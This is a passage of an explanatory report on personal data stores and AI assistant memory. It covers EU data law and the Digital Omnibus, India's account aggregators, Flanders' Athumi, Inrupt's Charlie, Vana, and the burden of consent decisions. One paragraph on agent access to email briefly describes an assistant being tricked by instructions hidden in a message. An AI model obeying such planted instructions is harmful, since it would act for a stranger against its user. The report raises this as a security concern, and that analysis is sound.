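| What Alice can find | Only what is in her store | Only what connected organisations hold |
| Refusing a reader | The store can refuse | Each organisation has to follow her rules |
| A service closes | Her copy survives | That service's data disappears from view |
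| An attacker breaks in | Her data, and possibly that of others on the same host | Possibly many people's data at many organisations |

Enforcement is the most important difference, because a store can withhold data from a company that has never had it, whereas the query layer sends rules to companies that already have the data. An organisation could also disconnect, and Alice would then be unable to see its records or send it rules.

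Which design works better depends on the data. A hospital has to keep its own records, so a copy in Alice's pod would do little to limit what the hospital does with them. The query layer would at least let her see those records. No company needs to hold her notes and preferences permanently, so a store can protect them by refusing access.

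## The law on moving data into a store and on using it for AI

Alice's store starts empty, and companies hold most of what she would put in it. OpenAI has her chats, a shop has her orders, and the maker of her glucose sensor has her readings. EU law gives her four rights to a copy of such data. Two come from the GDPR, one from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, and one from the Data Act, which covers connected devices. In each example the company is the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

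| Right | Who may ask | For what data | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (access) | The person the data is about | All personal data the controller has about them | A copy, in a common electronic format if they asked electronically |
| GDPR, Article 20 (portability) | The person the data is about | Data they provided, if the controller processes it automatically under consent or a contract | A structured, machine-readable format, sent straight to another controller where technically feasible |
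| DMA, Article 6(9) | A user of a designated platform, or a third party the user authorises | Data the user provided or generated by using the platform | Free tools, with continuous and real-time access |
| Data Act, Articles 4 and 5 | Whoever owns or rents a connected device, who may also name a third party to receive the data | Data from the device and its related services that the company can readily obtain | A structured, machine-readable format, in real time where feasible |

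### Derived data and assistant memory

The right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR covers the most data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Nowak* case that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so opinions and inferences about a person count. Like the participants in the memory study, Alice can therefore ask OpenAI for ChatGPT's memories of her, including those ChatGPT inferred. A company normally has a month to reply, but it can send files that no other program can import.

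Article 20 requires a more useful format but covers less data, only what the person has "provided". In guidelines published in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" broadly to include data a service observes, such as the heart rate a fitness tracker records, but not what the company infers from it. Alice's messages to ChatGPT qualify, and a memory she dictated presumably does too. An inference such as "User likes Nirvana" does not. Paraphrases of what she said are harder to classify.

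Article 20 also applies only to processing based on consent or a contract. If a company instead relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require the user's agreement, the user can ask for access to that data but has no right to a portable version.

Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act suits a personal data store best because it provides a continuous supply of data rather than the single copy provided under the GDPR. For example, Google offers an interface through which an approved app can collect a user's search or YouTube history with the user's permission. The article covers only services that the European Commission has designated. Virtual assistants are eligible, but the first designations, in September 2023, did not include any. A chatbot's memory is covered only if the Commission designates the chatbot, and even then the article does not mention inferences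 about the user.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, entitles Alice to her raw glucose readings but not to a risk score that the sensor's maker calculates from them with its own complex software. The act covers virtual assistants only when they operate a connected device, so it would cover the record of Alice telling a speaker to turn down the heating but not a note that she is vegetarian.

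The act also bars companies designated as "gatekeepers" under the DMA, including Google, from receiving data that a user obtained under the act from a device's maker. People who keep a store could easily break this rule by accident. Alice can put the readings in her store, but if she then gives Google's assistant access, Google is not allowed to accept them. A smaller AI company is allowed to. The access rules described earlier have no field for where data came from, so her store would not warn her.

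### What companies sent when people asked

Wong and Henderson (2019), in *The right to data portability in practice*, tested Article 20 by sending 230 data portability requests to a wide range of organisations. The replies came in many file formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's standard, and some organisations confused portability with other rights. The experiment took place soon after the GDPR took effect, when many companies were still working out what it required.

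*Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) examined what data 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in the EU, would export and whether they would import data from elsewhere. The biggest services exported more and accepted more imports than smaller ones, the opposite of what one would expect if large companies feared losing customers to rivals. The paper's explanation is that no infrastructure existed for sending data directly from one service to another, so people received a file and had to find somewhere to put it, and generous exports did the large companies little harm.

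The file could go into a personal data store, but a program would still have to convert it. Both studies are several years old, and neither covered AI assistants.

Broad access requests may become easier to refuse. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. Under it, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, such as by trying to provoke a refusal so they can claim compensation, or by offering to drop the request in return for some benefit. Alice is doing neither, but the proposal's explanatory text also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, and someone filling an empty store would naturally ask for everything.

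At present, a person's reasons for requesting their data don't matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a first free copy of medical records even if the aim was to sue the dentist. The proposed abuse rule would apply to access requests but not to Article 20, so a careful requester could cite Article 20 for chats and use Article 15 only for the inferences.

The Omnibus would also add a reason to withhold device data. A company could refuse to disclose trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would reach a country with weaker protection, including through an EU firm under foreign control. If Alice's pod host were a subsidiary of a company based in such a country, a device maker might use this ground to refuse to send it some data.

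### Who is responsible for a pod

The GDPR places its duties on controllers and on processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions. It is written for cases where a company holds a person's data and the person makes requests of the company. A personal data store fits this poorly, because the person decides who reads the data, a host stores it, and other companies read it for their own purposes. *Decentralized Data Processing* (Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues, 2020) examined how the GDPR's roles apply to these stores and found the division of responsibility uncertain.

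The organization that reads the data is the easiest party to classify, while the roles of the others are disputed. For example, a university that reads Alice's glucose readings for a study is a controller for its copy because it chose the purpose.

One view is that Alice is the controller and her host is her processor. This fits the idea that she is in control and keeps the host from using her data for its own purposes. However, the GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, which surely include keeping one's own calendar. If the GDPR does not apply to Alice, the host has no controller to take instructions from.

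On another view, the host is a controller too, at least for storage, because it chooses the servers, the security and how long to keep backups. The GDPR's preamble gives this view some support, since under it the household exemption does not protect companies that provide the means for household processing. Hosts have good reason to resist being classed as controllers, because a controller must answer access requests and have a legal ground for all its processing.

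Alice's legal position changes when her store contains other people's data. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, a Swedish church volunteer posted details about fellow parishioners on a personal web page. The Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not apply, because anyone on the internet could read the page. Much the same reasoning would apply to an owner who opened a pod of group chats to the public. The Court has also interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, though the operator received only anonymous statistics. Alice could conceivably share responsibility with a service if she let it read her friends' messages.

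These classifications determine whom Alice can sue after a leak and who must report it. They also affect imports, because Article 20 provides for direct transfer "from one controller to another". A company could therefore argue that it has no duty to send data straight to a host that is only Alice's processor. She could still ask for the file and upload it herself. The 2017 guidelines expressly cover people storing their data for personal use on a private device or in a private cloud.

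### Data intermediaries

Since September 2023, the EU's Data Governance Act has set separate rules for companies that connect people willing to share data with organisations that want it. The rules probably cover a service that passes researchers' requests to thousands of pod owners and collects their answers, but not a host that only rents out storage. A provider they cover must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own ends. When it serves individuals, it must also act in their best interest.

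The Commission's Omnibus proposal would make the regime voluntary, with the Commission arguing that the market is young and needs more flexible rules to grow. A provider that wanted the EU's label and logo would apply to a national authority, which would have 12 weeks to decide, and registration would be valid across the EU. The provider would still have to promise not to use the data for itself. A larger provider could offer extra services through a functionally separate part of its business instead of forming a separate legal entity. It could do so only if the client asked for the extra service, the provider used the data only to perform it, and the price of the basic service did not depend on buying it. A gatekeeper could not keep the label if it offered such extras.

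These conditions would be appropriate for a company that sold both a personal data store and an AI assistant, because it would have to keep the two apart and could not train on what the assistant read. But a company that disliked the conditions could choose not to have the label, and then only general laws such as the GDPR would apply. The voluntary version therefore helps Alice choose a trustworthy provider but does little about untrustworthy ones. How much protection is lost by making the rules voluntary depends on how many providers would have followed the compulsory version, and the Commission still describes the market as emerging.

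The European Parliament seems inclined to ask for stricter rules. In June 2026, a draft opinion from its legal affairs committee proposed strengthening registration and supervision and protecting the neutrality of intermediaries (European Parliament, 2026). The civil liberties and industry committees, which are in charge, published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report contains new rules on data intermediation and more oversight under the Data Act, and keeps most of the safeguards for people's rights that the civil liberties committee had drafted earlier that month. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* described a draft that strengthened privacy protections and rolled back some of the Commission's relief for businesses. These drafts are not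 the Parliament's position, which requires a vote.

### India's account aggregators

In India, neutral intermediaries carry personal data on a large scale, though only for finance. Since September 2021, companies called account aggregators, licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, have passed records between banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms with the customer's consent.

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of bank statements. The lender sends a request to the shopkeeper's aggregator, whose app shows which data the lender wants and why, how often it may fetch them and how long it may keep them. If the shopkeeper agrees, the bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them. The consent is a signed, machine-readable record, much like the grants and usage policies described earlier. The shopkeeper can withdraw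 it to stop further fetches.

India's finance ministry reported in September 2025 that about 112 million users had linked accounts and that more than 2.2 billion accounts could be linked. No personal data store has nearly as many users. Part of the reason is that the system solved the problem described in the openPDS paper, in which users and services each wait for the other to join. Every bank uses the same format, and since 2023 the Reserve Bank has required lenders that join to receive data to supply it too, if they have any. Customers also benefit immediately, often through a quicker loan decision.

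The comparison has limits. An aggregator stores nothing, so the shopkeeper has no collection of data that an AI assistant could use. The lender holds a readable copy after the transfer, and only a legal promise limits how long it keeps that copy. The figures count linked accounts and don't measure how often people refuse a request, which is hard to do when a loan depends on it. Still, the system suggests that common formats and an obligation to supply data matter more for adoption than where the data is stored. In the EU, Article 20 lets each company choose its formats and does not require compatible systems.

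### Training AI without asking

All of these rights and services concern data that passes through Alice or her store, but AI developers get much of their data elsewhere. If she described her diabetes on a public forum in 2014 and a developer copied the forum, her store never received a request, so its rule against training had no effect. A policy binds only a company that agreed to it and perhaps one that read the data under it. The GDPR determines whether the developer needs her consent.

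Many AI developers rely on legitimate interest rather than consent when they train on personal data. Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis in preliminary proceedings and declined to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Whether legitimate interest covers AI training remained contested.

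The Commission's Omnibus would settle whether companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new Article 88c would allow it "where appropriate". Companies would still have to meet the three-part test for legitimate interest, and other laws could still require consent. They would also have to minimise the data they use, tell people more, guard against models disclosing data they retain, and give everyone "an unconditional right to object".

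The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, as the Irish presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the renumbered Article 88bis keeps the Commission's main idea that a company could develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest without asking for consent. The balancing test stays, and safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground.

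The right to object is weaker in the Council's text, however. The Commission's proposal would have given Alice an unconditional right to object to training. The Council's text instead refers to the existing Article 21 of the GDPR. Under that article, she would have to give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company could carry on if it demonstrated compelling reasons that override them. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional under Article 21.

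noyb's *AI* (2026) makes this point more sharply. The privacy group, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that the references to existing articles add nothing, since those articles apply anyway. It stresses that the rule would reach people who have never used an AI product and data that they entered decades ago. Both points hold up. noyb also maintains that the company's interest would automatically prevail, and this goes too far if the balancing test survives as Cornelißen describes. In practice the gap between the two readings may be small, because each company does its own balancing first, and someone who disagrees has to find out, complain and wait.

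An objection is also much less effective after training than before it, because removing data from a trained model is unreliable. Alice has to know that a developer has her forum posts before she can object, and by then the model may be finished. A machine-readable signal could have let people object everywhere at once. However, the Commission's proposed Article 88b on browser signals would not have done this for training, because it covered only objections to direct marketing.

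Alice's forum posts concern health, a specially protected category of data on which the Council is stricter. Cornelißen reports that such data may be in the training data only as an incidental residue, and that a company may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds some must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This duty protects Alice only if the company checks its training data for health information.

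The Council also added a rule on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names and other direct identifiers removed. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after the EU's data protection authorities warned against narrowing it. But under the new Article 25a, Cornelißen explains, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people in it. If Alice's store released her readings under a random number to a company that could not identify her, the company would not have to answer her access requests or give her a chance to object. Her usage policy, as a contract, might then be her main protection.

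A store still makes a legal difference for data that exists nowhere else. If an AI provider reads Alice's notes under a grant that allows only answering her questions, it cannot simply switch to training on them, because the GDPR restricts new purposes and the provider accepted her terms. The Commission's explanatory text also lists people's reasonable expectations, and whether a company respects technical signals against AI training, as factors in the balance. A dated rule in Alice's store is good evidence of what she expected.

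### What has to happen before any of this is law

The Council's text is a negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Talks between the two institutions and the Commission can begin only then. Two weeks before the Council's deal, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart. Until a final text takes effect, the present GDPR applies, intermediaries must still notify the authorities, and developers that rely on legitimate interest for training bear the legal risk.

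## Who pays for personal data stores

Alice's legal rights can help her fill a store, but running one costs money. The store needs servers, backups, security updates and somebody to help when she loses her password. Few people see enough benefit at the start to pay for this themselves, so most projects have sought money from governments, companies, charities or buyers of data.

### The two-sided problem

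Suppose Alice needs an hour to set up a store, and each service that reads it saves her ten minutes of filling in forms. She breaks even once six services read it. Suppose also that a shop has to spend $200,000 to connect its systems and earns an extra $2 a year from each customer who has a store. It needs 100,000 customers with stores to recover the cost in a year. If 1% of people have stores, only a shop with at least ten million customers will find this worthwhile.

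The figures are invented, but they show why both sides can sensibly wait. Economists call this a two-sided market because the value to each group depends on how many of the other group have joined. Card companies overcame this reluctance to join by rewarding shoppers and charging shops. India's account aggregators did so with a common format and a rule that lenders who receive data must also supply it.

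Personal data stores have to compete with assistant memory, which doesn't have this problem. OpenAI provides both the storage and the service that uses it, so ChatGPT's memory needs no setup and is useful to Alice within days.

### Why AI providers keep the memory

AI providers also have a reason to make memory hard to move. In *Protocols and Power*, written for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that as models become more alike, companies compete on "context", meaning what they know about each user and project. Better context improves an assistant's answers, so people use it more and the company learns more about them. Someone who leaves has to start again with an assistant that has no information about them.

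Their own evidence suggests that this advantage has limits. Cursor, an AI code editor, grew from nothing to more than $100 million in yearly revenue in 18 months while competing with companies that held far more user data. Accumulated data makes it harder to leave a product, but many people will still leave for one that is clearly better.

In an example from Stanford HAI's workshop report, Alice has studied maths for months on an app called Math Kingdom and switches to Fantasy Academy, which imports a file with her level, her typical mistakes and her preference for worked examples. Fantasy Academy has good reason to accept the file, because it gains a customer it can teach well from the first day. Math Kingdom loses a customer and has no commercial reason to produce the file.

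The same imbalance appears among AI assistants. In August 2025, Moure and colleagues noted that OpenAI did not let other developers read a user's ChatGPT memories through an API (an interface for programs), even with the user's consent. Anthropic, which has far fewer consumer users to lose, has let people paste memories from other assistants into Claude since October 2025. They can also ask Claude to write out its memories and copy the text elsewhere.

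Such an export is incomplete because it contains the assistant's notes but not the conversations behind them. In tests by Hu and colleagues, answering from notes alone made one memory design perform much worse but barely affected another, so the loss depends on how the new assistant works. A plain list also may not show which items the user stated and which the old model inferred, so the new assistant could treat an old guess as a fact. Stanford HAI therefore wants any standard for moving memory to distinguish stated items from inferred ones.

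A full archive of chats avoids the first problem, but somebody has to process it again. Moure and colleagues would prefer a live connection. An assistant could offer its memory to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI applications request data and actions from other services. Users could also choose a separate memory service that all their assistants read and update, much as in the Human Context Protocol. Such services exist, but Moure and colleagues found no agreed standard for what the services should share or how they should ask for consent.

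### Flanders

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, tried to solve the two-sided problem with public money. In December 2022 its parliament voted unanimously to create Athumi, a public company for exchanging sensitive data between citizens, businesses and government. Inrupt, which supplied the server software, described a system of pods for all 6.5 million citizens.

The first use was for job applications. Recruitment agencies often need to see a candidate's diploma, but private companies cannot query the government's database of qualifications. Instead, a job seeker links the agency to their government profile, creates a pod, asks the government to put the diploma in it and chooses how long the agency may read it. The agency gets a certified copy, and the job seeker doesn't have to find and scan the original. Randstad, a large recruitment company, was Athumi's partner. itsme, a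 Belgian identity app, later introduced a similar way for students to prove their enrolment. Inrupt described a plan for payroll data that would let a landlord see someone's gross wages without the rest of the payslip.

Computable, a Belgian computing magazine, reported at the launch in May 2023 that Athumi was aiming for about 5,000 companies and a million transactions by the end of the year. Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), gives 5,332 companies and 913,000 transactions. Those figures cover four data platforms, including one for property sales and one for roadworks. A third, which shows builders where cables and pipes run, received 283,229 requests for plans that year. The totals therefore don't show how many people used a pod.

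In March 2024 Athumi and Inrupt renewed their partnership for several years, to meet what Inrupt (2024) called demand from businesses. By October 2026, no vault was ready after three years and tens of millions in start-up capital, according to *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) on the Dutch news site Drimble. This criticism presumably concerns the personal vault promised to every citizen, since Athumi had launched the diploma service in 2023.

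Flanders had advantages that most projects lack. The government held data that people needed and could vouch for it, and citizens already had a login. But the project lacked frequent use. People show a diploma to an employer only a few times in their lives, and each further use required its own study and partners. Athumi's report describes separate feasibility studies for student certificates and for the energy certificates of buildings.

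A government app did much better. According to *Jaarrapport 2025*, the annual report of the region's digital agency, Digitaal Vlaanderen, the app for citizens' government profiles passed one million downloads in 2025, partly because it had added service vouchers, which households use to pay for subsidised domestic help. Inrupt describes the pod as a tab in that profile. The download figure doesn't measure pod use, but it suggests that a store would spread faster as part of a service people already use every week.

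### Inrupt and Charlie

Inrupt, the company Berners-Lee co-founded, sells to organisations, which pay for the software and offer it to their own users, so nobody has to persuade individuals to buy a store. Biometric Update's *inrupt enters growing digital wallet market with pitch from www inventor* reports that in 2024 Inrupt added a data wallet that companies could brand as their own. In *The Web’s Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone* (2025), Inrupt promised businesses less legal liability and better knowledge of their customers.

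Its latest product grew out of a short story, *Charlie works for Bob* (Berners-Lee, 2017). In the story, Bob is fed up with assistants such as Alexa and Siri because they work for other people. He gets an AI called Charlie, and because Charlie works only for him, he gives it much more data than he would give the others.

Inrupt now offers Charlie to banks, and Bruce (2026) explains how it would work. A customer's data sits in a vault that the bank helps manage, and the bank can add spending patterns, income history and balances. When the customer asks a chatbot a financial question, Charlie selects the relevant data, removes or disguises personal details and asks for consent before sending anything. The customer stays anonymous to the chatbot, and Charlie keeps the record of the exchange in the vault.

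Banks might pay for personal data stores because they fear losing their customers to AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI and Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, launched a personal finance feature in ChatGPT. Bruce, who runs Inrupt, warns banks that customers will come to discuss money in ChatGPT, leaving the bank as "a ledger, not a relationship partner". His warning is also a sales pitch, but the fear gives companies outside the AI industry a reason to pay for a store. Earlier projects struggled to find such buyers.

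It also changes whom Charlie works for. Bruce says Charlie works for both the bank and the consumer. Both have an interest in keeping Alice's account history away from OpenAI, but their interests conflict if she asks whether to move her mortgage to a cheaper lender. The bank pays for Charlie and can have it adapted for its customers. Alice would also want to know whether she could take the vault with her if she moved. Inrupt builds on Solid, which should make this easier, but moving a store between hosts still has the difficulties described earlier.

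Disguising private details also has limits. In the MemPrivacy tests, even the best model at finding these details in messages missed some. An unusual combination of income, rent and town can identify a person without a name. A customer who connects an account directly to ChatGPT would bypass Charlie.

Charlie was not on general release by mid-2026. In an account of the 2025 Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Inrupt had announced that it was "here now". But in June 2026, Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* said the company was working with selected companies and governments to release it, and invited the public to join a mailing list. That month, New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, also reported that Inrupt was still working to create it.

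### The Open Data Institute

No single bank or government has much reason to pay for the parts of Solid that its competitors would use too, such as the specifications. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit that Berners-Lee co-founded, has been Solid's steward since 2024. It helped launch Solid26, the stable version of the specifications, and plans working groups in which organisations from one sector test that version and report what is missing. It also tracks the barriers to adoption that developers report. The ODI's *Solid open call* invites a first group of projects that would use Solid for social good.

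In the earlier example, this work reduces the $200,000 the shop must spend, and a shared specification lets it spend that money once rather than for every type of data store. The work does not give the shop customers who have data stores. The ODI's open call might bring some, though charitable projects are usually small.

### Paying people for their data

Vana offers money instead of convenience. People export data such as their Reddit or ChatGPT history and upload it to a pool whose members make decisions together. AI developers pay to use the pool, and contributors receive digital tokens in return. Vana counts about 1.5 million participants, many more than most personal data stores have attracted.

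The promise of payment gets people to join before there are many buyers, which solves half of the two-sided problem. Whether they stay depends on how much buyers pay, and each person's share is likely to be small. If a developer paid $1.5 million for data from all the participants, each would get a dollar. A token's price also depends on speculation, so it may be a poor measure of what the data is worth. The number of participants doesn't show how many have earned a worthwhile amount.

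Vana is also a poor fit for someone who wants lasting control, because a developer that trains a model on the pool keeps what the model learned even if a contributor later leaves. Participants have more say than Reddit users whose posts a company sells without asking, but they have it mainly when the data is sold.

Two older companies expected businesses to pay for access to data that people had collected about themselves. Personal, an American company founded in 2009, gave people private digital vaults for their details. In 2017 its consumer service merged with digi.me, a British company whose app gathered a person's data from social networks, banks and other services into storage the person already used, such as Dropbox. Personal's product for companies, TeamData, became a separate business. digi.me's design reduced hosting costs and meant the company did not hold the data, but people could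 do little with what they collected because few apps requested it.

### Whether language models change the economics

The case for trying again is that an AI assistant can use nearly everything in a store. Stanford HAI points out that a film service's software could once use only film ratings, and a search engine's could use only searches, so data was worth little outside the company that had collected it. A language model can read calendars, emails, medical notes and purchase records together. It may be less precise than specialised software but is far easier to apply to something new.

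Stanford HAI gives two reasons why a user-controlled store is now more feasible. The first, which Shah and colleagues also give, is that people can now state their preferences in ordinary language. The second is that agents need to work across many applications, so a central record saves the user from explaining the same things to each one.

This weakens the two-sided problem. Alice used to need six services before her store was worth an hour's work. Now she needs only one, an assistant that can read the store, and the companies she deals with don't have to change anything. Many assistants already support MCP, so one connector can serve several of them. Language models can also sort through the mixed formats that Haddadi and colleagues encountered, though they still make mistakes when extracting facts.

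The argument is weaker as an explanation of why people would choose a store over their assistant's built-in memory. Both save Alice from repeating herself. A store is better mainly if she uses several assistants, expects to switch, or wants to keep some things from the provider. If most people stick with one assistant, they may notice no difference. Anything that makes personal context more valuable also gives AI providers a stronger reason to keep it. Stanford HAI expects switching to become harder if a few providers end up holding most people's assistant memory, and warns that schools and clinics could end up renting access to information about their own students and patients.

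Language models would not have saved the Flemish project either. Agencies could already read diplomas without them, and people still had no reason to use their pods again the following week. An assistant could provide that reason, but somebody would have to build one that people prefer to ChatGPT or connect the pod to ChatGPT itself.

### A practitioner's three attempts

In 2026, the technology publisher O'Reilly published an essay by a web developer who had spent about a year trying to keep a personal record that several AI agents could use. Claude had learned the developer's writing style and ChatGPT had information about current projects, but neither could use the other's information. The developer didn't object to each agent forming its own impression, but also wanted a separate record that any approved agent could read.

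| Where the record was | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text files on a laptop | Easy to read, copy and track changes | Out of reach on a phone and for agents running elsewhere |
| A private web server | Any approved agent could connect from anywhere | The developer had to handle security, backups and outages, and lost offline editing |
| A prototype app using Apple's iCloud | Apple handles identity and copying between devices | It depends on Apple, and managing permissions remains hard |

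The developer also learned from the text files what such a record needs. It should show whether a person or an agent wrote each entry, and an agent's observations should be proposals that the owner accepts or rejects. Entries need dates because some facts become outdated. An agent connected to a work account should not see anything about the owner's family.

The developer argues that earlier projects such as Solid lacked mainstream demand and that agents now create it, even among people who would never use the term "personal data store". The essay supports this only in part. The developer wanted a store enough to build three, but their family, who use agents every day, would never manage a folder of text files, and the essay doesn't describe them asking for anything else. Better evidence would be people paying for a store, or keeping one after a free trial.

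For the developer, control means being able to inspect the record, decide who may use it and export all of it as plain text files, which does not require running the server. Under that definition, Apple could host Alice's store if the export worked and agents from other companies could connect. Some note-taking apps already come close. Bear keeps notes on Apple devices and lets users share them with agents by tag, and Craft lets users choose which documents an agent may read or change. The developer had not yet found an app that kept a lasting record of which entries came from an agent.

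### Access to mail, calendars and messages

Most of what an assistant needs arrives through other companies' services, whoever hosts the store. The assistant must read Alice's calendar to tell her whether she is free on Thursday, and to book a meeting it must also be able to write to the calendar and send an email. Schneier, a security expert who joined Inrupt in 2019, wrote in *Privacy for Agentic AI* that a useful assistant needs as much access, and therefore as much trust, as an email provider or a smartphone.

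The companies that run these services decide what outside programs can do. According to Moure and colleagues, Reddit, Twitter and Meta have closed their APIs or started charging for them. Glean's AI searches office data. Salesforce, which owns Slack, and the office software makers Atlassian and Notion limited what Glean could read while launching competing products. AI companies can also restrict access, as Anthropic did when it temporarily cut off the coding tool Windsurf from direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf.

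Even an open API may leave out the most useful data. Meta's assistant can personalise its answers using a person's Facebook and Instagram history, but Meta provides no API that would let Alice give a rival assistant the same profile. Her own store might hold her posts and photos, but not what Meta had inferred from them.

MCP does not remove this dependence, because it only standardises how an assistant makes requests, and a service still has to respond to them. It may even help the largest AI companies, since each new connection lets ChatGPT read more of Alice's data, while the connected services cannot read her ChatGPT memory. Moure and colleagues also point out that email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate both email and browsers by offering better products that worked well together.

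They therefore want regulators to require the largest platforms and all major AI providers to let approved developers read a user's data, with the user's consent and at no charge. The data would include what the user provided, what the service observed and the inferences that shape the service, including assistant memory. Approved applications could also act for the user, within set limits and for a set time. If providers still refused to let people take their assistant memory elsewhere, competition authorities could treat forcing users onto a provider's own memory as an illegal tie between two products.

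The proposal goes well beyond the EU's portability rights, which do not generally let an assistant send an email. Banking is the main precedent for letting outside companies both read people's data and act for them. Under an EU directive, banks must let licensed companies read a customer's account data and start payments, free of charge. In the United States, banks and financial technology companies voluntarily agreed on a common format, which about 114 million customer connections used by 2025. That format covers only reading, and the arrangement is fragile. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has complained that the intermediaries create security risks and strain banks' systems.

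The security objection is stronger for an assistant than for a budgeting app. Bank records have a fixed format and payments have well-tested checks, while an assistant with permission to send email could follow instructions that a stranger hid in a message. Moure and colleagues propose approving developers, limiting the number of requests and settling in advance who is liable. Those measures would stop many dishonest developers, but they would not stop an honest developer's assistant from being tricked, so requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything would still matter.

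A platform can raise the same objection to keep competitors out while giving its own assistant full access. The developer's move to iCloud shows how strong that position is, because a server outside Apple's system would have had to rebuild every link to contacts, calendars and messages that Apple's own assistant already has. Alice could keep an excellent store with a small independent host and still find the assistant built into her phone more useful, because only that assistant can read her messages.

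## Whether individuals can and should decide alone

Even if Alice's store could collect everything, she would still have to decide who gets what. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, want to go beyond the EU's portability rights and give each person "dominion" over their data, gathered in their own secure space. They suggest that people who worry about privacy may give their data away because they lack practical tools. Critics doubt that better tools would be enough, because people may be unable to make so many decisions, their data often describes other people too, and many cannot realistically refuse.

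### 240 decisions

Suppose Alice uses ten applications, keeps eight kinds of data and distinguishes three purposes: providing a service, research and training AI. If she decides on each combination separately, she faces 10 × 8 × 3 = 240 decisions. At 30 seconds each, they take two hours, and every new application adds another 24 decisions. Two hours is bearable, but 30 seconds is too short to find out what an application will do with her data.

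Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. Meaningful consent requires a person who is informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to weigh the risks. In the United States, companies commonly publish a notice and treat silence as agreement, though hardly anyone reads the notices. The GDPR requires an active "yes" for each purpose, which produces lists of separate requests. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still describes such choices as wild guesses. Judging one organisation properly would mean questioning its engineers, reading its contracts with other companies and examining its algorithms, and thousands of organisations hold data about each of us.

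A store collects requests for Alice's data in one place and can reuse her earlier answers, but she learns little from it about what happens inside the company that asks. Kurteva and Domingue, in *Towards Cultivating Decentralised Data Privacy, Interoperability and Trust with Semantic PETs*, warn that this kind of control can burden people because it relies on the unrealistic assumption that they know the law and their rights.

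In practice, people often rely on familiar names. In *Solid-Enabled Personal Online Data Stores*, Theys, Haegemans and colleagues (2024) watched ten people use the Flemish diploma service to apply for a job through Randstad. Most skimmed the explanations because they trusted Randstad, yet they feared sharing something important by accident. The process involved four brands. When the screen described a WebID as the address of their data vault, some people took it for a street or email address. After finishing, participants generally found the service easy and useful. All ten already knew Randstad, so the study can't show how people treat a company they distrust.

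*Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,335 people and a prototype test with 17 others. People responded best to uses that reduced paperwork, which suggests that a design that adds 240 decisions would be less welcome.

Research on phone permissions also shows how well people make such decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,682 decisions by 307 people about whether 14 popular apps could use data and features such as the camera, contacts or location. When an app needed access for something the user had just tried to do, people refused only 8% of the time. They refused 55% of clearly unnecessary requests, almost the same share as for requests that were a matter of preference (54%). The situations were hypothetical and the apps well known,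 which may have made people less careful.

### Letting rules and assistants decide

Alice can reduce her decisions to 24 by writing one rule for each kind of data and purpose and applying it to every application. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) describes testing two levels of detail with seven heart patients and proposes grouping choices by purpose and automating some of them. A template could reduce the list to a single choice. For example, a diabetes charity could write one for people with glucose sensors after doing the research that Solove considers impossible for each patient to do.

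Simpler choices give people less precise control over their data. In Chen and colleagues' labelling system, for example, health and finances share one sensitivity level, so Alice can't hide one and leave the other visible if she relies on the levels alone.

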